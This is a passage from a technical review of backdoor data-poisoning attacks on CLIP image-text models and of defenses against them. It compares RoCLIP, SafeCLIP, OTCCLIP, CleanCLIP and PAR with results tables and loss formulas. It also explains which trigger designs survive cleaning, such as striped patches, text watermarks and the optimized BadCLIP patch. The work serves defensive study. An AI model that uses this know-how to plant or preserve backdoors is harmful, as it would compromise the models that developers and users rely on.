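The main experiment used one million pairs from CC3M, of which 150 (0.015%) were poisoned. The trigger was a 16 × 16 colored patch in the upper left corner. After 24 epochs of training from scratch, the attack success rate was 78% without a defense and 0% with RoCLIP. Yang and colleagues also tested targeted poisoning, which attacks particular images without a trigger. RoCLIP reduced its success from 15 of the 16 chosen images (93.75%) to two (12.5%).

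Zero-shot CA on ImageNet fell by almost a third, from 9.6% to 6.63%. Yang and colleagues still describe zero-shot performance as similar to CLIP's, because accuracy changed less on several of the ten test datasets and rose on a few. With a linear probe, ImageNet accuracy rose from 22.2% to 24.09%, which they attribute mainly to the altered images and captions.

Re-matching every second epoch ($K = 2$) protects against far more poison. Targeted poisoning never succeeded when poisoned examples made up 0.5% of the data, and it succeeded 12.5% of the time at 1%. But zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, fell from 34.9% without a defense to 30.1% with $K = 3$ and 21.3% with $K = 2$.

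A smaller experiment separated the two parts of RoCLIP. It used 100,000 pairs, 90 of them backdoored.

| Training method | Backdoor ASR | Targeted poisoning success | CIFAR-10 linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 42.3% | 75% | 62.1% |
| Altered images and captions only | 0.33% | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| Caption pool only | 0.67% | 0% | 60.1% |
| Both (RoCLIP) | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

Altering the images and captions alone stopped this backdoor almost completely, and accuracy was better without the pool. Random cropping may explain much of that success, because the patch always sat in the same corner and a crop often removes a corner. Altered copies did not help Bansal and colleagues, whose patch sat at random positions. When Yang and colleagues trained on poisoned data with CleanCLIP's two losses, ASR was 49%, the same as with ordinary training.

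They also tested RoCLIP on triggers that cropping can't easily remove. It reduced the success rate of Blended from 28% to 0.33% and of WaNet from 43.4% to 0.67%. But both attacks were weak even without the defense, far from the 99% that Bansal and colleagues achieved with more poisoned pairs and longer training. Yang and colleagues stopped at 24 epochs partly because further training makes the model easier to poison. RoCLIP therefore seems to slow how quickly the model learns the backdoor rather than prevent it from learning it.

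### How SafeCLIP separates the pairs

The RoCLIP paper shows why discarding the pairs with the lowest similarity, though simpler than replacing captions, doesn't work. The best threshold was chosen using knowledge of which pairs were poisoned, after one epoch of ordinary training in which the model had already seen every false caption. Removing 75% of the poisoned pairs required discarding 44.3% of the clean pairs when 0.01% of the data was poisoned, and 98.3% when 0.1% was.

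SafeCLIP tries to separate the pairs before that happens. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, designed it for the same data-only attacker as RoCLIP. (It is unrelated to Safe-CLIP, a method for removing unsafe content from CLIP.)

Training starts with five warm-up epochs that never compare an image with a caption. Images train against images and captions against captions, much as in CleanCLIP's self-supervised loss, but with one change. For image $j$, the warm-up loss is

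$$
-\log\frac{\exp(\langle n(u_j), \tilde{u}_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle n(u_j), \tilde{u}_k\rangle/\tau)} ,
$$

where $n(u_j)$ is the embedding most similar to $u_j$ in a pool of recent image embeddings. The loss thus pulls together the altered copy of an image and a different, similar image. Captions have a corresponding loss and pool. Without this change, images that share a trigger could form a tight cluster of their own, which is the weakness of CleanCLIP's loss on poisoned data. With it, a triggered dog should end up near other dogs, while its banana caption ends up near other captions about bananas.

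SafeCLIP still has to link the images to the captions, or their similarities would mean little. To do this, it trains for one epoch on all pairs with the ordinary contrastive loss, at a learning rate of 0.000005, a hundredth of the normal rate. This is enough to bring large groups, such as dog images and dog captions, roughly together. The few poisoned pairs have too little influence at this rate to overcome the distance that the warm-up created.

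Next, SafeCLIP computes the similarity $s_j$ between image and caption in every pair. It fits a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the similarities as a blend of two overlapping bell curves and estimates the center, width and share of each. The probability that a pair belongs to the curve with the higher center is

$$
p_j = \frac{\pi_1\,\mathcal{N}(s_j;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\pi_1\,\mathcal{N}(s_j;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\pi_2\,\mathcal{N}(s_j;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)}, \qquad \mu_1 > \mu_2 ,
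$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the shares of the two curves, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve with the given center and variance. A pair is safe if $p_j$ is above 0.9 and risky otherwise. The two curves don't correspond to clean and poisoned pairs. On CC3M, only 17.8% of the pairs started out as safe, so nearly all of the risky pairs were clean. Yang and colleagues accept this because the safe set is what has to be free of poison. When 0.05% of CC3M was poisoned, the poison rate in the safe set was about 0.0006%, which works out at roughly three poisoned pairs out of 1,500.

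In the main training that follows, SafeCLIP alters the images and captions of the safe pairs and trains on them with the contrastive loss. Risky pairs contribute only to the losses within each modality, so the model can learn from their images and captions without linking the two. After each epoch, SafeCLIP ranks the pairs again by similarity and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the data. A poisoned pair that entered the safe set can drop out at the next ranking, and most clean pairs eventually enter it if training lasts long enough.

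The ranking could also let poisoned pairs into the safe set early, because their similarity would rise if the model began to learn the trigger. The losses on the risky pairs help prevent this. When Yang and colleagues trained without these losses, targeted poisoning succeeded 12.5% of the time on all three datasets, compared with 0% for the full method.

The makeup of the first safe set also depends on the number of low-rate epochs. With one, 0.09% of the poisoned pairs entered the set. With none, 12.28% did, because the similarities carried too little information, and with two, 6.8% did, because the model had started to learn the false captions. Raising the learning rate of the single epoch tenfold still left the final success rate of targeted poisoning at 0%, so the later training can apparently tolerate some errors in the initial split.

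### SafeCLIP's results

Yang and colleagues trained models from scratch on all of CC3M and compared SafeCLIP with RoCLIP at $K = 2$. The table gives ASR for each trigger, with CA on ImageNet in the last row.

| Trigger | Share of data poisoned | No defense | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 0.05% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Label-consistent | 0.15% | 58.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Blended | 0.15% | 100% | 0% | 0.3% |
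| WaNet | 0.15% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean accuracy | | 19.4% | 5.8% | 18.2% |

Both methods stop the attacks, but only SafeCLIP leaves a model about as accurate as one trained without a defense. Some of RoCLIP's lost accuracy may come from shorter training, since it trained for 24 epochs and the other models trained for 48. Yang and colleagues limited RoCLIP to 24 epochs because longer training weakens its protection, so a developer would also have to choose between longer training and stronger protection.

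On two smaller datasets, SafeCLIP reduced the ASR of Blended from above 90% to 2% (MSCOCO) and 5% (Visual Genome). Its 0% ASR for BadNet on Visual Genome is weak evidence of protection, since BadNet reached only 1.3% there without any defense.

Accuracy depends on how much time the safe set has to grow. On one million pairs from CC3M, the set started at 11.4% of the data. When Yang and colleagues extended training from 48 to 64 epochs, the set reached 80%, and CA rose from 9.87% to 12.6% with no increase in ASR. A lower threshold would admit more data from the start, but lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 made the poison rate in the first safe set about 17 times as high.

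The amount of poison SafeCLIP can handle is less clear. Yang and colleagues report that when 0.5% of the data was poisoned, they could not separate most of the poisoned pairs after the warm-up, yet they also report an ASR of 0% for BadNet at that rate on MSCOCO. The later rankings may have removed the pairs that the first split missed, or BadNet may be weak on this dataset, where its ASR reached only 31% without a defense at the standard rate of 0.05%. It's hard to tell which, because the paper doesn't give the undefended ASR at 0.5%.

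Yang and colleagues also tested an attack on the losses within each modality. The attacker adds a trigger to images of the target class and keeps their correct captions, so that the image encoder learns to associate the trigger with the class. With 0.15% of the million pairs poisoned, SafeCLIP put 94.5% of the triggered images in the risky set, and ASR under a linear probe was 0%. This attack reuses an existing idea from work on image encoders. Yang and colleagues did not try the harder test of optimizing a trigger to make a poisoned pair look safe after the warm-up.

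### OTCCLIP: comparing regions with words

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP both assess each image-caption pair using one embedding for the whole image and one for the whole caption. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, argue that this hides details that could reveal a false caption. Their method, OTCCLIP, keeps RoCLIP's pool and re-matches captions every second epoch, but chooses each caption by comparing regions of the image with individual words.

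It does this with optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Each region $u$ of the image and each word $v$ of the caption has a weight, and $C_{uv}$ is one minus the similarity between them. A transport plan $T$ sets how much of each region's weight goes to each word. The distance between the image and the caption is the cost of the cheapest plan that uses up every weight exactly:

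$$
\min_{T}\sum_{u}\sum_{v} T_{uv}\,C_{uv}, \qquad \sum_v T_{uv} = k_u, \quad \sum_u T_{uv} = q_v, \quad T_{uv} \ge 0
$$

Here $k_u$ and $q_v$ are the weights of the regions and the words. For example, suppose an image has two equally weighted regions, a dog and some grass, and a caption has two equally weighted words, "dog" and "grass". If the correct matches have costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and the other two costs are much higher, the plan with the lowest total cost matches each region to its own word, for a total of $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.15$. If a caption about bananas has a cost of 0.9 for every region and word, its total is 0.9 under any plan, so OTCCLIP selects the caption about the dog. In practice, Zhang and colleagues add a term that makes the calculation faster but slightly less exact.

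The model then trains on the new pairs with the contrastive loss. Two other losses use the same kind of distance, one between the regions of an image and the words of its new caption, and one within each modality. These losses are meant to limit the damage from captions that fit only part of an image.

Zhang and colleagues compared the three defenses on one million pairs from CC3M. The table again gives ASR, with CA in the last row.

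| Trigger | No defense | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 93.25% | 11.72% | 0% | 0% |
| Label-consistent | 71.0% | 5.31% | 0% | 0% |
| Blended | 99.30% | 23.71% | 5.47% | 0.3% |
| WaNet | 97.42% | 26.27% | 3.43% | 0% |
| Clean accuracy | 9.6% | 6.63% | 9.87% | 10.50% |

The older defenses do worse here than in the tests by Yang and colleagues, who reported 0% for both against all four triggers on a dataset of this size. The gap is larger on MSCOCO, where Yang and colleagues reported 2% for SafeCLIP against Blended, while Zhang and colleagues measured 36.67% for SafeCLIP and 0% for OTCCLIP.

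More poison could explain these differences, but the backdoor poison rates that Zhang and colleagues report are doubtful. They give 0.5% for the million pairs and 5% for MSCOCO, far above the rates used to test SafeCLIP. BadNet without a defense succeeds exactly 31.0% of the time on MSCOCO in both papers, although the stated poison rate is a hundred times higher in the later one. That much extra poison should have made the attack stronger, so either the stated rate is wrong or some of the figures come from the earlier paper.

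The accuracies can't be compared fairly either. The figures for ordinary CLIP, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP agree with those in the earlier papers, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues copied them. RoCLIP's 6.63% comes from 24 epochs of training with $K = 3$, while OTCCLIP trained for 32 epochs and re-matched every second epoch. OTCCLIP's 0.6-point lead over SafeCLIP could easily come from such differences in training.

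A test within the paper gives better evidence for the new matching method. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with CLIP's usual similarity and kept the rest of OTCCLIP, CA fell from 10.50% to 8.60% and the success of targeted poisoning rose from 0% to 12.5%. Comparing regions with words therefore helps, at least on this dataset. It also takes longer, at 2 hours 7 minutes per epoch compared with 1 hour 23 minutes for RoCLIP. SafeCLIP took 4 hours 11 minutes in the same test, although the SafeCLIP paper had estimated that the method adds only about 30% to total training time.

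OTCCLIP also withstood a trigger optimized to reduce the transport distance between a poisoned image and its caption, with an ASR of 0% on MSCOCO and Visual Genome. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how well this trigger works on an undefended model, and BadNet reached only 31% and 6.9% on these two datasets. A test on a million pairs from CC3M, where BadNet succeeds over 90% of the time, would have been more convincing.

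### Older triggers in a pretrained model

BadCLIP++ (Liang et al.) tested RoCLIP and SafeCLIP in the common setup, where the victim is OpenAI's pretrained model. Each cell gives CA, then ASR, in percent.

| Trigger | No defense | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | 59.69 / – | 58.32 / – | 20.94 / – |
| BadNet | 58.67 / 97.00 | 57.90 / 91.06 | 19.25 / 0.11 |
| Blended | 58.69 / 99.62 | 57.95 / 88.81 | 17.41 / 0.00 |
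| WaNet | 58.42 / 98.37 | 57.99 / 63.46 | 17.35 / 0.02 |
| SIG | 58.45 / 89.48 | 57.91 / 52.17 | 16.46 / 0.03 |
| SSBA | 58.48 / 50.28 | 57.96 / 34.79 | 17.42 / 0.01 |
| TrojVQA | 58.60 / 98.25 | 57.94 / 94.35 | 16.89 / 0.02 |

RoCLIP now preserves accuracy but fails to stop the attacks, the reverse of its results in training from scratch. SafeCLIP stops all of them but reduces the model's accuracy to about a third of its original level. The same holds for the optimized triggers of BadCLIP and BadCLIP++, which have ASRs above 90% under RoCLIP and below 0.4% under SafeCLIP.

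RoCLIP must have started from the pretrained model here, because training from scratch on 500,000 pairs could not have produced a CA of 58.32%. Six times as many pairs give only about 19%. Starting from a pretrained model probably undermines the defense, which relies on clean pairs dominating the early updates while the model learns poisoned pairs more slowly. A pretrained model already fits the clean pairs well, so the poisoned pairs are among the few with large errors left to correct, and the model can learn the trigger quickly in the epochs that use the original captions. After that, the pool caption most similar to a triggered image is likely to be about bananas, and re-matching strengthens the backdoor.

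The number of poisoned pairs alone can't explain the failure. Yang and colleagues also used about 1,500 BadNet pairs on CC3M, and RoCLIP kept ASR at 0% there. But those pairs were spread among 3 million, so the poisoning rate was a sixth of that in the common setup. The common setup's higher rate may have contributed to the failure.

SafeCLIP's low accuracy is harder to explain. Its CA of 20.94% looks like the result of training from scratch. If Liang and colleagues ran SafeCLIP that way, the comparison with RoCLIP would mostly reflect the different starting points. However, 500,000 pairs seem too few to reach that accuracy from scratch, since SafeCLIP reached only 9.87% on a million pairs and 18.2% on all of CC3M. The model may instead have started from OpenAI's weights and lost most of its accuracy in the warm-up, much as CleanCLIP's self-supervised loss reduced accuracy when used alone.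 Training on the small initial safe set would then have had to restore the alignment between images and captions.

Liang and colleagues conclude that SafeCLIP makes a model almost unusable, and a loss of almost 39 points does rule it out for a developer who wants to add 500,000 suspect pairs to a good pretrained model. If the developer is training from scratch, it is fairer to compare SafeCLIP with ordinary training on the same data, and on CC3M it scored about one point lower. But Yang and colleagues did not test SafeCLIP on the hundreds of millions of pairs that a useful CLIP model needs.

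## Cases where CleanCLIP fails against simple triggers, and Perturb and Recover

CleanCLIP can fail even when nobody has optimized an attack against it. It often leaves the backdoor in place when the trigger consists of stripes, shapes or text instead of random noise. If the developer pretrained the model with a self-supervised loss, CleanCLIP can remove the backdoor only by greatly reducing the model's accuracy. Naman Deep Singh, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein reported the problem with structured triggers in *Perturb and Recover* and proposed a different form of clean fine-tuning, called PAR.

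### Stripes, triangles and a watermark

Singh and colleagues assume a data-only attacker who uses the BadNet and Blended methods but replaces the random noise with a regular pattern. They tested four such triggers:

- BadNet-Stripes is a 16 × 16 patch of stripes, each one pixel wide and in a random pure color.
- Blended-Stripes covers the whole image with such stripes at a strength of 3%, which makes them hard to see.
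- Blended-Triangles adds low-contrast triangles with sides of 14 pixels at a strength of 15%.
- Blended-Text writes the word "Watermarked" across the image in half-transparent red letters.

They planted each backdoor by fine-tuning OpenAI's CLIP for five epochs with the ordinary contrastive loss on 400,000 pairs from CC3M, about 2,000 of them poisoned. They then ran CleanCLIP on 250,000 other CC3M pairs. RoCLIP is meant for training on suspect data, so they applied it while fine-tuning the pretrained model on the poisoned dataset for 24 epochs. The table gives ASR for the ResNet-50 version.

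| Trigger | No defense | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, noise | 99.2% | 75.1% | 14.5% |
| BadNet-Stripes | 99.8% | 82.0% | 62.3% |
| Blended, noise | 99.4% | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Blended-Stripes | 95.6% | 7.0% | 61.8% |
| Blended-Triangles | 85.7% | 37.1% | 48.7% |
| Blended-Text | 95.6% | 59.1% | 42.4% |
| WaNet | 99.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Drawing stripes instead of noise in the same small patch raises the ASR after CleanCLIP from 14.5% to 62.3%, and on ViT-B/32 from 6.4% to 86.8%. Singh and colleagues tuned CleanCLIP's settings on the striped patch, so the settings don't explain the difference. With only 0.05% of the pairs poisoned, or about 200, BadNet-Stripes reached an ASR of 92% before any defense.

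How much CleanCLIP lowers the attack success rate depends on the model and the target label. On ViT-B/32, the rate fell to 15.2% for Blended-Stripes but stayed at 91.4% for Blended-Triangles. For BadNet-Stripes, CleanCLIP left the rate at 37.7% when the target label was "refrigerator" instead of "banana", and at 72.9% when it was "strawberry". Singh and colleagues also tested a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, and SigLIP, a similar model with a different training loss. CleanCLIP left BadNet-Stripes at 84.5% on ViT-L/14 and 56.8% on SigLIP, and Blended-Text at 83.4% and 87.6%.

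RoCLIP nearly stopped Blended-Stripes but did little against an ordinary noise patch, so its success doesn't depend simply on whether the trigger is noise or structured. It did far better against the noise version of Blended here than in the BadCLIP++ tests, but it also lowered clean accuracy by about ten points, compared with almost none in those tests. The two groups evidently trained it very differently, and neither set of results is a reliable measure of how well RoCLIP can protect a pretrained model.

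### Do the altered images decide which triggers survive?

Singh and colleagues attribute CleanCLIP's failure to the way it alters images. Its self-supervised loss trains the encoder to represent an image and an altered copy similarly, so the encoder learns to ignore whatever the alteration changed. If an alteration resembles random noise, this training also weakens triggers made of such noise. Stripes and letters resemble none of the alterations and usually remain visible after them.

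To test this, they added stripes to CleanCLIP's alterations and cleaned two models again. The ASR of Blended-Stripes fell from 61.8% to 0.1%, with no loss of clean accuracy, but the ASR of Blended-Text fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. An alteration that matches the trigger therefore removes the backdoor almost completely but gives little protection against a different pattern. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to guess which of countless patterns the attacker chose.

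The experiment doesn't settle why noise triggers are easier to remove. Showing that noise-like alterations are the reason would require testing whether the ordinary BadNet backdoor survives without them, and Singh and colleagues don't report such a test.

They also tried to remove BadNet-Stripes by giving the self-supervised loss more weight. Even at a weight of 1,000, ASR stayed roughly constant while accuracy fell. A higher learning rate was more effective:

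| CleanCLIP's learning rate | CA | ASR for BadNet-Stripes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 55.5% | 89.1% |
| 0.00002 (used in the comparisons) | 53.0% | 62.3% |
| 0.00003 | 49.8% | 16.8% |

These results are consistent with CleanCLIP's self-supervised loss helping when the alterations happen to cover the trigger. Otherwise, the defender has to give up accuracy to lower the ASR. Singh and colleagues conclude that the self-supervised loss isn't what removes backdoors, and that the method works only by damaging the original model. That conclusion is too strong, because in their own test with added stripes, the backdoor disappeared when they changed only the alterations and kept the learning rate the same. In the original CleanCLIP experiments, adding the self-supervised loss also removed most of a backdoor that the contrastive loss alone had left intact.

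### Models pretrained with a self-supervised loss

CleanCLIP's success also depends on how the developer pretrained the model. Several successors to CLIP add a self-supervised loss to pretraining because it improves zero-shot accuracy. Verma and colleagues compared models pretrained this way with models pretrained on the contrastive loss alone. They used two datasets, CC3M and a set of six million pairs they call CC6M, and poisoned 0.05% of each. All the BadNet models trained from scratch had an ASR above 99% before cleaning.

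They cleaned each model with CleanCLIP, trying up to 14 learning rates, and looked for the most accurate version that met their 5% standard for ASR. The table shows that version's change in accuracy relative to the poisoned model. The CC3M row is calculated from the accuracies they report, although they describe that loss as about 20%.

| Backdoor and training | Contrastive loss only | With self-supervised loss |
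|---|---|---|
| BadNet, ResNet-50 from scratch on CC3M | +3% | −17% |
| BadNet, ResNet-50 from scratch on CC6M | +1% | −45% |
| BadNet, ViT from scratch on CC6M | −30% | −41% |
| BadNet, OpenAI's model fine-tuned on CC6M | −17% | −33% |
| Label-consistent, from scratch | +10% | −16% |

On CC6M, CA fell from 23.86% to 13.05% in the model pretrained with both losses. The direction is the same in every row, so a badly chosen learning rate is an unlikely explanation. The ViT row also shows that cleaning can lower accuracy even in a model pretrained with the contrastive loss alone.

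These figures are optimistic, because Verma and colleagues again chose the best version by its ASR. In the models pretrained with both losses, the best version appeared partway through the run, and further fine-tuning could lower accuracy and raise ASR again. A defender who trained to the end would probably do worse. Five poisoned pairs in the cleaning data also did more damage to these models than to those pretrained with the contrastive loss alone. The CC6M model lost about 80% of its accuracy before its ASR fell to 5%, and the CC3M model's ASR never fell below 90%.

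Verma and colleagues suggest that CleanCLIP might fail here because it uses the same two losses as pretraining. If a model already does well on both, fine-tuning on them would change its weights little. They tested this by adding a third loss, deep clustering, which trains the image encoder to sort images into 1,000 groups. The groups came from the model's own embeddings in one version and from a much more accurate SigLIP model in the other, which gave the defense an advantage it wouldn't normally have. Neither version cleaned the model without a large drop in accuracy, so adding a different loss isn't enough.

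Their remaining, more general claim is that a stronger pretraining objective makes the model learn the backdoor more strongly. The self-supervised loss could do this if the trigger survives in the altered copies, as it may when CleanCLIP's losses run on poisoned data, but this experiment doesn't test that.

The groups differed in batch size, which complicates the comparison. The models with both losses trained in batches of 128, half the size used for the others, and so received twice as many updates per epoch. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Bansal and colleagues also used batches of 128 for their contrastive models, and CleanCLIP still removed most of the backdoor with little drop in accuracy.

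A developer who wants a more accurate model may choose the self-supervised loss and unknowingly make a later cleanup harder. An attacker who controls training could also choose it for that purpose.

### How PAR works

PAR pushes the model's embeddings of clean images and captions away from where they were, and uses the contrastive loss to restore the matches between images and captions. The idea is that clean pairs can rebuild these matches but contain nothing that would rebuild the link between the trigger and the target label. The method does not require guessing what the trigger looks like.

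The defender starts by making two copies of the suspect model. One copy stays frozen, and the other trains. At each step, both copies embed the same batch of clean pairs, and PAR measures how far apart their embeddings are:

$$
D_{\text{img}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert u_j - u_j^{\text{old}}\rVert^2, \qquad
D_{\text{txt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert v_j - v_j^{\text{old}}\rVert^2
$$

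Here $u_j$ and $v_j$ are the embeddings from the copy being trained, and "old" marks those from the frozen copy. Because all embeddings have length one, each squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos$, the same measure Bansal and colleagues used for triggered images. It ranges from 0 for identical embeddings to 4 for opposite ones.

The perturbation term averages the two distances, but counts each one only while it is at or below a threshold $\delta$:

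$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{PERT}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{1}[D_{\text{img}} \le \delta]\,D_{\text{img}} + \mathbb{1}[D_{\text{txt}} \le \delta]\,D_{\text{txt}}\right)
$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Training then minimizes

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{PERT}} .
$$

Because of the minus sign, the model lowers its loss by moving away from the frozen copy. Once both distances pass the threshold, the distance term stops affecting training and only the contrastive loss remains, so the model can recover its accuracy. If the embeddings drift back within the threshold, the term takes effect again. Without the threshold, the model would keep moving away throughout training and lose accuracy.

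Singh and colleagues set $\delta$ to 2.15 for CLIP. At that distance the average cosine similarity between an old embedding and a new one is about −0.08, so the two are almost at right angles. A model can change this much and still work because CLIP compares images only with captions. If all the image and caption embeddings move together, their similarities stay the same.

This also means the loss can't guarantee that the backdoor disappears. Rotating every image and caption embedding in the same way would satisfy the perturbation term and leave every similarity intact, including the one between triggered images and "banana". Training doesn't seem to produce such a rotation. In the run that Singh and colleagues plot, the contrastive loss rose sharply at the start, which a shared rotation would not cause, and then fell as the model recovered. ASR dropped as the embeddings moved away and kept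 falling afterward.

PAR's loss doesn't depend on the trigger, but PAR also alters images in two mild ways. It adds random noise to half of the images on average, and equally often it blanks out a patch covering between 0.5% and 1% of the image. These alterations matter more than the argument for PAR suggests. Against Blended-Stripes, ASR was 18.7% with blanked patches alone and 0.1% with both. Since noise doesn't look like stripes, this result counts slightly against the view that alterations help only against triggers they resemble.

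### What PAR removes and what it costs

Singh and colleagues ran PAR for ten epochs on the same 250,000 pairs as CleanCLIP, and each step takes about the same amount of computation. They chose the threshold so that both methods would give about the same CA on the ResNet-50 model with BadNet-Stripes, then kept it for the other triggers and for ViT-B/32. The table gives ASR after cleaning.

| Trigger | CleanCLIP, ResNet-50 | PAR, ResNet-50 | CleanCLIP, ViT-B/32 | PAR, ViT-B/32 |
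|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, noise | 14.5% | 6.3% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| BadNet-Stripes | 62.3% | 42.4% | 86.8% | 50.1% |
| Blended, noise | 19.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Blended-Stripes | 61.8% | 0.1% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Blended-Triangles | 48.7% | 10.3% | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Blended-Text | 42.4% | 18.1% | 62.9% | 37.3% |
| BadCLIP | 40.1% | 30.4% | 19.6% | 18.2% |

PAR does at least as well as CleanCLIP against every trigger, at nearly the same clean accuracy. But the striped patch still works on two in five images with ResNet-50 and on half with ViT-B/32. Results for this trigger also vary, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points over three runs.

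PAR lowers CA by about four or five points on both models. It also lowers the CA of clean models, reducing that of OpenAI's unpoisoned ResNet-50 from 59.6% to 54.3%. Raising the threshold reduces ASR further but also reduces CA. On ViT-B/32, raising it from 2.15 to 2.3 reduced the ASR of BadNet-Stripes from 50.1% to 40.6% and CA from 54.4% to 52.3%.

Part of PAR's advantage comes from its learning rate, which starts high and falls quickly. When Singh and colleagues ran PAR with CleanCLIP's schedule, the BadNet-Stripes backdoor still worked on 51.5% of images and Blended-Stripes on 25.4%. With its own schedule, PAR removes the Blended-Stripes backdoor, although Singh and colleagues describe the schedule as having little effect. Even with CleanCLIP's schedule, PAR beats CleanCLIP's 61.8%, so the perturbation term also contributes.

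On the larger ViT-L/14, PAR reduced the success rates of BadNet-Stripes to 0% and Blended-Text to 17.0%, compared with more than 83% for both after CleanCLIP. However, PAR also left CA about three points lower than CleanCLIP did, so this comparison is not at equal accuracy. On SigLIP, where the two methods had similar CA, the success rates after PAR were 36.6% and 30.9%, respectively.

PAR is less dependable when people use CLIP for search. Singh and colleagues tested this by counting how often a caption naming the target appeared among the five best matches for a triggered image from COCO. On ViT-B/32, Blended-Triangles still succeeded 91.5% of the time after PAR, although its ASR in classification was 15.9%. Raising the threshold barely changed this. The target has to rank first in classification but only in the top five in search, so the attack can still succeed in search after PAR weakens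 the link between trigger and target.

PAR also needs a fair amount of clean data to remove the striped patch backdoor. With 50,000 pairs instead of 250,000, BadNet-Stripes still succeeded 76.8% of the time and CA fell to 48.4%. Blended-Stripes was much easier to remove, with a success rate of 13.4% after cleaning with 50,000 pairs and 0.5% with 100,000. In one test, poisoning 50 of the 250,000 cleaning pairs did limited damage, and the Blended-Stripes success rate still fell to 10.7%.

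Most of these backdoors came from a short round of fine-tuning and may be shallower than those from pretraining. Singh and colleagues also cleaned one model trained from scratch on a million pairs, using poisoned images from the SafeCLIP experiments. PAR reduced the ASR of Blended from 91.3% to 0%, but that model had a CA of only 5.9%, and noise-based Blended is the kind of trigger PAR removes most easily. They did not test PAR on a CLIP model pretrained with an added self-supervised loss, so it is unknown whether PAR can clean the models on which CleanCLIP performed so badly in Verma and colleagues' experiments.

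### Cleaning with generated images

A defender may not have 250,000 pairs known to be free of poison, so Singh and colleagues tried PAR with pairs from SynthCLIP, a dataset whose images come from a text-to-image model. The table gives CA and then ASR on ViT-B/32.

| Trigger | 250,000 real pairs | 250,000 generated pairs | 500,000 generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet-Stripes | 54.4 / 50.1 | 50.0 / 15.9 | 48.0 / 3.7 |
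| Blended-Text | 56.1 / 37.3 | 49.5 / 5.9 | 49.3 / 5.2 |

Generated pairs removed much more of the backdoor but lowered accuracy by another four to seven points. Singh and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the difference between generated images and the real ones in pretraining. The same difference may help remove the backdoor, because unfamiliar data changes the model more. On ResNet-50, where they varied the threshold, real and generated pairs gave similar trade-offs between CA and ASR, with slightly lower accuracy for the generated ones. Generated data therefore looks like a workable substitute when real data is unavailable, but its lower ASR doesn't make it better than real data. Retrieval suffered less, and with 250,000 generated pairs its accuracy on COCO matched or slightly exceeded the result with real pairs.

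### Tests against an informed attacker and BadCLIP

Singh and colleagues tested one attack that they call adaptive. PAR pushes a model away from its current state, so an attacker might hope to use it to push the model back into an earlier, backdoored state. The researchers cleaned a model that had the Blended-Stripes backdoor, poisoned it again, and ran PAR a second time. The original backdoored model was a possible solution because it was far from the newly poisoned one, but PAR didn't restore it, and ASR fell from 98.0% to 0.1%. CA also fell, from 53.7% to 48.2%, in addition to the drop from the first cleaning.

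This is a narrow test of an attacker who knows PAR. It uses a trigger that PAR had already removed almost completely, and the attacker doesn't change the trigger or the training loss in response to the defense. An attacker could look for a backdoor that survives when the embeddings move, or use the striped patch, which PAR often fails to remove. Singh and colleagues did not try any attack optimized against PAR's loss.

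Singh and colleagues did test BadCLIP, whose creators optimized it to survive clean fine-tuning but not PAR in particular. For ResNet-50, they used the poisoned model published by Liang and colleagues, who had reported that CleanCLIP left an ASR of 89.6% at a CA of 54.0%. With the settings Singh and colleagues found, CleanCLIP left an ASR of 40.1% at a CA of 53.8%, so much of BadCLIP's apparent resistance to CleanCLIP came from how the defense had been tuned. PAR reduced ASR further, to 30.4%, at a CA of 53.4%.

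The ViT-B/32 result in the table, 18.2% after PAR, is weaker evidence. Singh and colleagues optimized the trigger patch with BadCLIP's code but planted the backdoor with ordinary contrastive training, without the special training BadCLIP uses to make it last.

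## BadCLIP: a trigger that resembles the target class to the model

BadCLIP's trigger is a patch whose pixels the attacker has adjusted so that OpenAI's clean CLIP places triggered images near the target class, banana, even before any poisoning. Noise patches, stripes and watermarks have no connection to bananas until poisoned training links them to the word. Liang and colleagues first posted the attack in November 2023, eight months after the CleanCLIP paper appeared, and designed it to survive clean fine-tuning and to escape tools that inspect a finished model for backdoors.

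Another attack from the same conference is also called BadCLIP. In *BadCLIP: Trigger-Aware Prompt Learning for Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, Bai, Gao and colleagues (2024) leave all of CLIP's weights unchanged and put the backdoor in a small added network that generates part of the text prompt for each image. *Perturb and Recover* tested the attack by Liang and colleagues.

### Two design principles

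Liang and colleagues describe pretraining, poisoning and cleaning as three rounds of learning about the same weights. If $\Theta$ stands for the weights, $D_1$ for the poisoned dataset and $D_2$ for the defender's clean data, Bayes' rule gives

$$
P(\Theta \mid D_1, D_2) \propto P(D_2 \mid \Theta)\,P(D_1 \mid \Theta)\,P(\Theta).
$$

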